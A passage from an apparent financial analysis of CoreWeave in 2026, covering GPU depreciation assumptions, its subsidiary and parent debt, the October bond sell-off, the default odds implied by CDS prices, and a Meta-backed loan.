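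CoreWeave might not report an operating profit if it went back to depreciating its equipment over five years instead of six. Its operating income was $207 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. The change would raise depreciation on the equipment by 20%, which would erase that profit if the depreciation exceeded about $1 billion in the quarter. It probably did, because depreciation and amortization averaged about $600 million a quarter in 2025 and CoreWeave has since doubled its running power.

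Adjusted EBITDA, a common measure of profit, leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, so assumptions about how long chips last don't affect it. CoreWeave reported adjusted EBITDA of $838 million for the third quarter of 2025. Its adjusted operating income, which subtracts depreciation, was $217 million.

### The short sellers' argument

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, made the best-known version of the depreciation argument in a post on X the day CoreWeave cut its forecasts. He wrote that the big cloud companies were inflating their earnings by extending the assumed useful lives of equipment built around Nvidia chips, which have a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The post named Oracle and Meta, but not CoreWeave.

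Other short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have criticized CoreWeave by name. Kerrisdale Capital announced a bet against its shares in September 2025 and described the company as a heavily indebted GPU rental business with little to set it apart. Jim Chanos, known for his bet against Enron, has questioned whether CoreWeave earns an adequate return after a realistic allowance for its chips' loss of value. Their case doesn't depend on which depreciation schedule CoreWeave uses. If GPUs lose their earning power in three or four years, a company that does little except rent them out has a bad business.

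Burry is too quick to infer a chip's useful life from Nvidia's product cycle, since an old chip still works after a new one comes out. The owner will keep running it as long as the rent it earns covers electricity, space and upkeep, and nothing more profitable could use the same power. Companies that know the equipment well have disagreed about how long that is. In 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

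CoreWeave's best answer is probably its contracts. Their average length, weighted by size, rose from four years to five during 2025. A customer with a five-year contract must keep paying even if the chips' market price collapses in the third year. When that contract ends, $10 billion of equipment on a six-year schedule has only $1.67 billion left to depreciate, so CoreWeave needs the open market for just the last year. After a three-year contract, $5 billion would remain.

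### What older chips have earned so far

The first large piece of evidence came on the same call as the guidance cut. Intrator told analysts that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. He called this a sign of the chips' lasting value. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came out in 2022, so these chips were probably no more than about three years old. On CoreWeave's depreciation schedule, they could have lost up to half their book value, while their rental price had hardly changed.

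That is hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years. But it was one contract, which management chose to mention, and CoreWeave did not disclose the length of the new term. Agrawal added that the company had signed several other deals for older GPUs that quarter, some with new customers.

The evidence became stronger in 2026. In August, management said on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that prices for earlier generations of chips were at or above where they had been years before. In November it told analysts that Hopper chips and the older Ampere chips were priced 30% to 50% higher than in the previous quarter. Global Data Center Hub points out that these were remarks on a call rather than a published price index, but thinks they undercut the main argument against companies that rent out GPUs if they hold up.

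Nvidia introduced the Ampere generation in 2020, so some of those chips must be close to the end of a six-year life. Judging by the Ampere figure, customers are still paying well for them. This is evidence that a GPU can earn money in its fifth year, and predictions in 2025 that older chips would soon be worthless have so far been wrong.

It doesn't show that the chips CoreWeave is buying now will do as well, because the price of an old chip depends on whether customers can get a new one. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour, and a new chip that does four times as much work rents for $4. A customer who can choose freely should pay at most $1 for the old one. In a shortage the new chip is unavailable, so the customer may pay $2 or even $3. When enough new chips arrive, the old chip's price can fall to $1 or less, even though the chip itself hasn't changed. If electricity and upkeep cost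 more than the chip earns in rent, the owner will switch it off.

A price that rises 30% to 50% in three months can presumably fall quickly too. Global Data Center Hub expects scarcity pricing to end when supply catches up. Buildings are a large part of the present shortage, as Denton showed, and the whole industry is trying to build more. Once CoreWeave can get new chips easily but still has too few powered shells, it will also have a reason to remove working chips early, because newer ones could earn more from the same electricity.

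The shortage does have a lasting benefit for CoreWeave, because chips that earn more now need to earn less later to repay their cost. But committed contracts brought in nearly all of its revenue in 2025, so higher market prices mostly raise revenue from chips that are new or whose contracts are up for renewal. Management attributed part of the improved profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 to short-term contracts. These let CoreWeave charge today's high prices but leave more of each chip's life exposed to future prices.

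CoreWeave has very few chips old enough to show how long they last. Its depreciation and amortization in 2023 was only $103 million, which corresponds to roughly $600 million of equipment on a six-year schedule. It paid $22 billion for property and equipment from 2023 to 2025, 87% of it in 2024 and 2025. Equipment that entered service in 2024 will not begin its fifth year until 2028, when it will be competing with several newer generations of Nvidia chips.

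## Debt and the bond sell-off of October 2026

CoreWeave bought most of these chips with borrowed money. Its debt more than doubled in nine months, from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 (CoreWeave, *Form 10-Q*, 2026) to $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. In October investors sold its bonds so heavily that their yield passed 16%, yet in December lenders competed to finance one of its deals at about 7%. Which part of the company owes each debt helps explain the difference.

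### Two layers of debt

The special-purpose subsidiaries owe the deal loans. The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., owes the notes and backs most of the vendor financing, which is credit from equipment makers and a software supplier. The main balances below come largely from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Debt at 30 September 2026 | Amount | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
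| Seven deal loans | $17.6 billion | subsidiaries, mostly with a parent guarantee |
| Senior and convertible notes | about $21 billion | parent |
| Recourse vendor financing | $6.9 billion | parent, directly or as backer |
| Revolving credit line | $1.2 billion | parent |

CoreWeave added $25.9 billion in debt between January and September. Of that, $14.5 billion came from notes and convertible notes, which have no chips or contracts pledged to them, and only $8.0 billion went into the deal subsidiaries. The company, however, describes its funding as anchored by secured lending, customer prepayments and operating cash flow.

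If a subsidiary defaults on a deal loan, the lenders can take its chips and customer payments before the parent's noteholders get anything from them. Most deal loans are also recourse debt, so lenders can claim any shortfall from the parent. The parent unconditionally guarantees everything owed on the $3.1 billion loan of May 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). For the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, which is reportedly backed by Meta contracts, CoreWeave disclosed a guarantee that covers only specified "bad acts", which in loans of this kind usually means misconduct such as fraud.

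The interest rate on a loan depends heavily on the customer behind it. At a floating rate, the March loan costs CoreWeave 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, the benchmark rate for dollar loans. The May loan costs 4.50 points over SOFR, even though the parent guarantees it in full.

### How the money moves through one deal

The $2.6 billion facility of August 2026 carries more risk than most because the loan lasts longer than the contracts backing it. The loan's term is about five years, and the average contract lasts about three (CoreWeave, 2026).

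Suppose CoreWeave buys $1 billion of equipment for such a deal. It sells the GPUs to the subsidiary, which can borrow up to 70% of the capital spending, or $700 million, and pass the money to CoreWeave. CoreWeave has to find the other $300 million. The company told analysts in November that deal loans can finance 70% to 100% of the spending, but the seven agreements that Cape Fear Advisors read allow loans of 60% to 90% of equipment cost, depending on the loan and the customer.

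The customers' fees then go into the deal's own account, and the parent gets only what is left after running costs and debt payments. Under the May loan, the subsidiary must eventually have at least $1.35 available for every $1 of debt payments, while the March loan requires $1.15. The March loan also requires a cash reserve for about three months of debt payments and operating expenses, according to CoreWeave (2026).

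If CoreWeave delivers late, the customer does not yet owe fees for the missing capacity, but the subsidiary still owes interest on what it has borrowed. Under the March loan, missing a site's delivery deadline can also make principal payments start earlier. CoreWeave may also have to return money. In *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors points to a clause that lets OpenAI cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control and recover its unused prepayments. Meta has a similar right. CoreWeave may have spent much of that money on the project by then.

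If CoreWeave breaches a customer contract so seriously that the customer can terminate it, lenders on the August loan and three others can stop the deal's cash from reaching the parent. Noteholders could then be hurt even if the subsidiary could still pay its own lenders. CoreWeave has not disclosed any such cash trap, refund or termination, and the customer at Denton agreed to wait.

The August facility's second weak point is that a contract can end before the debt is repaid. If the subsidiary in the example repaid its $700 million evenly over five years, it would still owe $280 million when a three-year contract ended. To stay on schedule, it would then have to earn $140 million a year plus interest, after running costs, by renting the chips to the same customer or a new one. That looks easy at 2026 rental prices, but the first of these contracts will probably not end until around 2029.

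CoreWeave presents the facility as a sign that lenders trust the long-term value of GPUs and will accept renewal risk. The claim has some merit, since the lenders could recover their $280 million by selling the chips for 28% of the original price. But they also have the parent's guarantee, so they did not have to rely on the chips alone. They charged 5.50 percentage points over SOFR, one point more than on the May loan.

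### The sell-off

In April 2026 the parent company, CoreWeave, sold $2.75 billion of unsecured notes that pay 9.75% a year and mature in October 2031. It said it would use the money for general corporate purposes, including repaying other debt. On 14 October the notes traded at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price would earn $9.75 a year on each $81 invested, or 12%, and gain another $19 if CoreWeave repaid the notes in full, for a total yield of more than 15%.

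CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day. By the next morning the yield had passed 16%, and the shares were down another 6% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026).

*AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes the immediate cause of the fall as hard to pinpoint. A high US inflation figure had pushed up government bond yields that morning, which tends to lower the price of other bonds. Chip shares had also fallen for six trading days in a row. But the average American junk bond yielded 8.13% the day before, so rising interest rates can account for only a small part of CoreWeave's 15% yield. Its rating was in the B category, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said its bonds were trading more like those rated CCC, a lower grade.

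Higher yields make it more expensive for CoreWeave to replace its notes or borrow more, though they do not raise the interest on notes it has already sold. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal, investment chief at the financial company Thrivent, said of the short-term borrowing by many AI companies. CoreWeave's need to refinance also grew during the third quarter, as the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of that principal, or roughly $5 billion to $7 billion, lies outside the deal loans, so customers' payments into the deal accounts will not automatically repay it.

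Intrator told staff in a memo on 14 October that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and that he was confident in the business model. The company said its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". The backlog was nearly three times the debt at the end of September, but that ratio overstates CoreWeave's ability to repay. Backlog is revenue before running costs, it arrives over many years, and deal lenders have first claim on much of it.

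CoreWeave's bonds fell further after the company reported good results, which suggests that the October sell-off was more than a brief panic. The April notes yielded 17.9% on 25 November, two weeks after CoreWeave had raised its revenue forecast. Investors had had time to read the accounts by then, though they could still be wrong.

### What the default insurance implied

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance against a borrower's default. Five-year protection on CoreWeave's debt rose from about 547 basis points at the end of June to 881 on 12 October, and then to around 1,000. At that price, insuring $100 of debt costs $10 a year. If CoreWeave defaulted and its bonds were then worth $40, the seller of the insurance would pay the other $60. Leaving aside interest on the payments, the seller breaks even if the yearly default rate is

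$10 ÷ $60 ≈ 16.7%.

At that constant rate, the chance of getting through five years without a default is e^(−0.167 × 5), or about 43%. The implied chance of default is therefore 57%. The result depends heavily on how much creditors would recover:

| CDS price | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 547 points | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| 881 points | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| 1,000 points | 46% | 57% | 63% |
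| 1,200 points | 53% | 63% | 70% |

Reuters reported that the price of around 1,000 points implied a "nearly 63 per cent" chance of default. If noteholders recovered 40%, as traders commonly assume, the price would have to be 1,200 points to imply that chance. For CoreWeave's notes, 40% may be too high, because the deal lenders have first claim on so many of the chips. A lower recovery would reduce the implied chance of default, though noteholders would lose more if CoreWeave defaulted.

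These percentages are not forecasts, because sellers of insurance want to be paid more than their expected losses, especially when they would have to pay out in a slump that also hurt their other investments. If this risk premium made up half the price of 1,000 points, the chance of default over five years would be about 34%, assuming 40% recovery. Nobody can observe the risk premium directly, and it probably rose during the sell-off. The jump since June still shows that investors had become much more worried about CoreWeave, less willing to bear risk, or both.

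### Other neoclouds and the landlords

Other neoclouds borrow from many of the same investors, so a fall in CoreWeave's bonds can make their next loan more expensive even if their customers are paying. The Australian data center operator Firmus, which Nvidia also backs, had already delayed its stock-market listing. That delay, like CoreWeave's losses, looks more like a result of investors' unease than of the October fall.

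CoreWeave's landlords are exposed to the company for longer than most of its lenders. Their leases to CoreWeave run for 12 to 15 years, according to an analysis by Measured AI that Cape Fear Advisors cites, while CoreWeave's long customer contracts run for four or five. CoreWeave therefore needs about three successive customer contracts for each building to cover the rent over the full lease. If CoreWeave failed, Core Scientific, one of the landlords, would need a new tenant for some or all of the 590 megawatts it has leased to the company.

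These rents are not part of the $46.9 billion. In March 2026 CoreWeave carried another $10 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet. It had $314 million in letters of credit, mostly to back leases, equal to about 3% of those liabilities. The buildings themselves gave landlords better protection, since powered space was scarce in 2026.

### The third quarter and the plan for 2027

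CoreWeave published its third-quarter results on 10 November. Revenue was $3.66 billion and operating income was $207 million, but interest expense was $846 million and the net loss was $709 million. Interest had been $536 million in the first quarter and $640 million in the second, when the company lost $626 million, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026).

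Interest has grown slightly more slowly than revenue, falling from 26% of revenue in the first quarter to 23% in the third. But operating income was only 6% of revenue, so CoreWeave's operating margin would have to roughly quadruple to cover interest at its present share. The company can pay its bills while reporting losses partly because depreciation, one of its largest costs, uses no cash. But it does need cash to repay the loans it used to buy the equipment.

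CoreWeave also raised the lower end of its 2026 capital spending forecast, from $35 billion to $37 billion, and left the upper end at $39 billion. Analysts expect capital spending of about $46 billion in 2027, when they expect the company to use over $27 billion more cash than it generates, according to *认购订单超100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 智通财经.

Management said it could pay for this without the bond market. It pointed to the expected $9 billion in prepayments and deposits, and said customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals. Agrawal said CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured parent debt through 2027 "at current yields". Dina reported that he projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period.

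Whether this is enough depends largely on how much the deal loans will finance. If they covered 90% of $46 billion, the parent would have to provide $4.6 billion, and at 70% it would have to provide $13.8 billion. It would also have to repay the $5 billion to $7 billion of principal outside the deal loans and pay interest on the notes. The plan looks feasible if the loans cover a large share and prepayments arrive on time, but at 70% CoreWeave would probably need to sell more shares or slow down.

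Prepayments also add less to CoreWeave's resources than they first appear to, because a customer who pays in advance pays less later. The loan agreements whose terms are public subtract money already received from a contract's value, so a large prepayment may leave CoreWeave less to borrow against. Customers may also be able to get some of the money back. In the third quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepayments out of deferred revenue, its account for services still owed, because the contracts had become cancellable.

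### The Meta-backed loan of December 2026

In early December CoreWeave set the terms of a six-year loan of about $4.35 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs for a Meta contract. Investors offered more than $10 billion, which let CoreWeave reduce the interest rate from 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark to 3. Lenders paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of debt. CoreWeave was still completing the agreement on 7 December.

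The borrower is a subsidiary, and its lenders have the GPUs, Meta's contract and an agreement for the site in Dalton, Georgia, as security. The rating agency Fitch expects to rate the loan A-minus, well inside investment grade, even though CoreWeave has a junk rating. The company calls the financing non-recourse, which means lenders generally cannot pursue the parent if the subsidiary fails to pay. The debt still appears to belong on CoreWeave's balance sheet, although 智通财经 reported that the structure keeps it off. CoreWeave counts the similar March loan in its total debt, and Cape Fear Advisors expects the same treatment for the new one.

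In November management had expected the loan to yield 7% to 7.5%. Meta's five-year notes paid 5.85%, and CoreWeave's April notes yielded about 18% late that month, so the loan was priced much closer to Meta's debt than to CoreWeave's. A difference of ten percentage points on $4.35 billion is $435 million a year in interest.

Most of that gap reflects who gets paid first. The lenders have first claim on Meta's fees, while the parent's creditors and shareholders depend on what is left over from this and every other deal. The parent must also cover overhead, its share of equipment costs and its guarantees on other loans. Pledging a good contract to a deal lender lets CoreWeave borrow at a lower rate but weakens the noteholders' claim. The noteholders benefit only if the deal later sends enough surplus cash to the parent.

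The lenders are still exposed to some of CoreWeave's own risks. Under the agreement CoreWeave has filed, Meta pays for services it receives, so the loan depends on CoreWeave opening the Dalton site and keeping it running. CoreWeave's partner there is Core Scientific, the provider behind the building delays of 2025. Part of the loan will stay in escrow until CoreWeave needs it for equipment, which limits what the lenders could lose to an early delay. Even so, they asked for 0.75 percentage points more than lenders had on the March loan, though Meta is the customer behind both.
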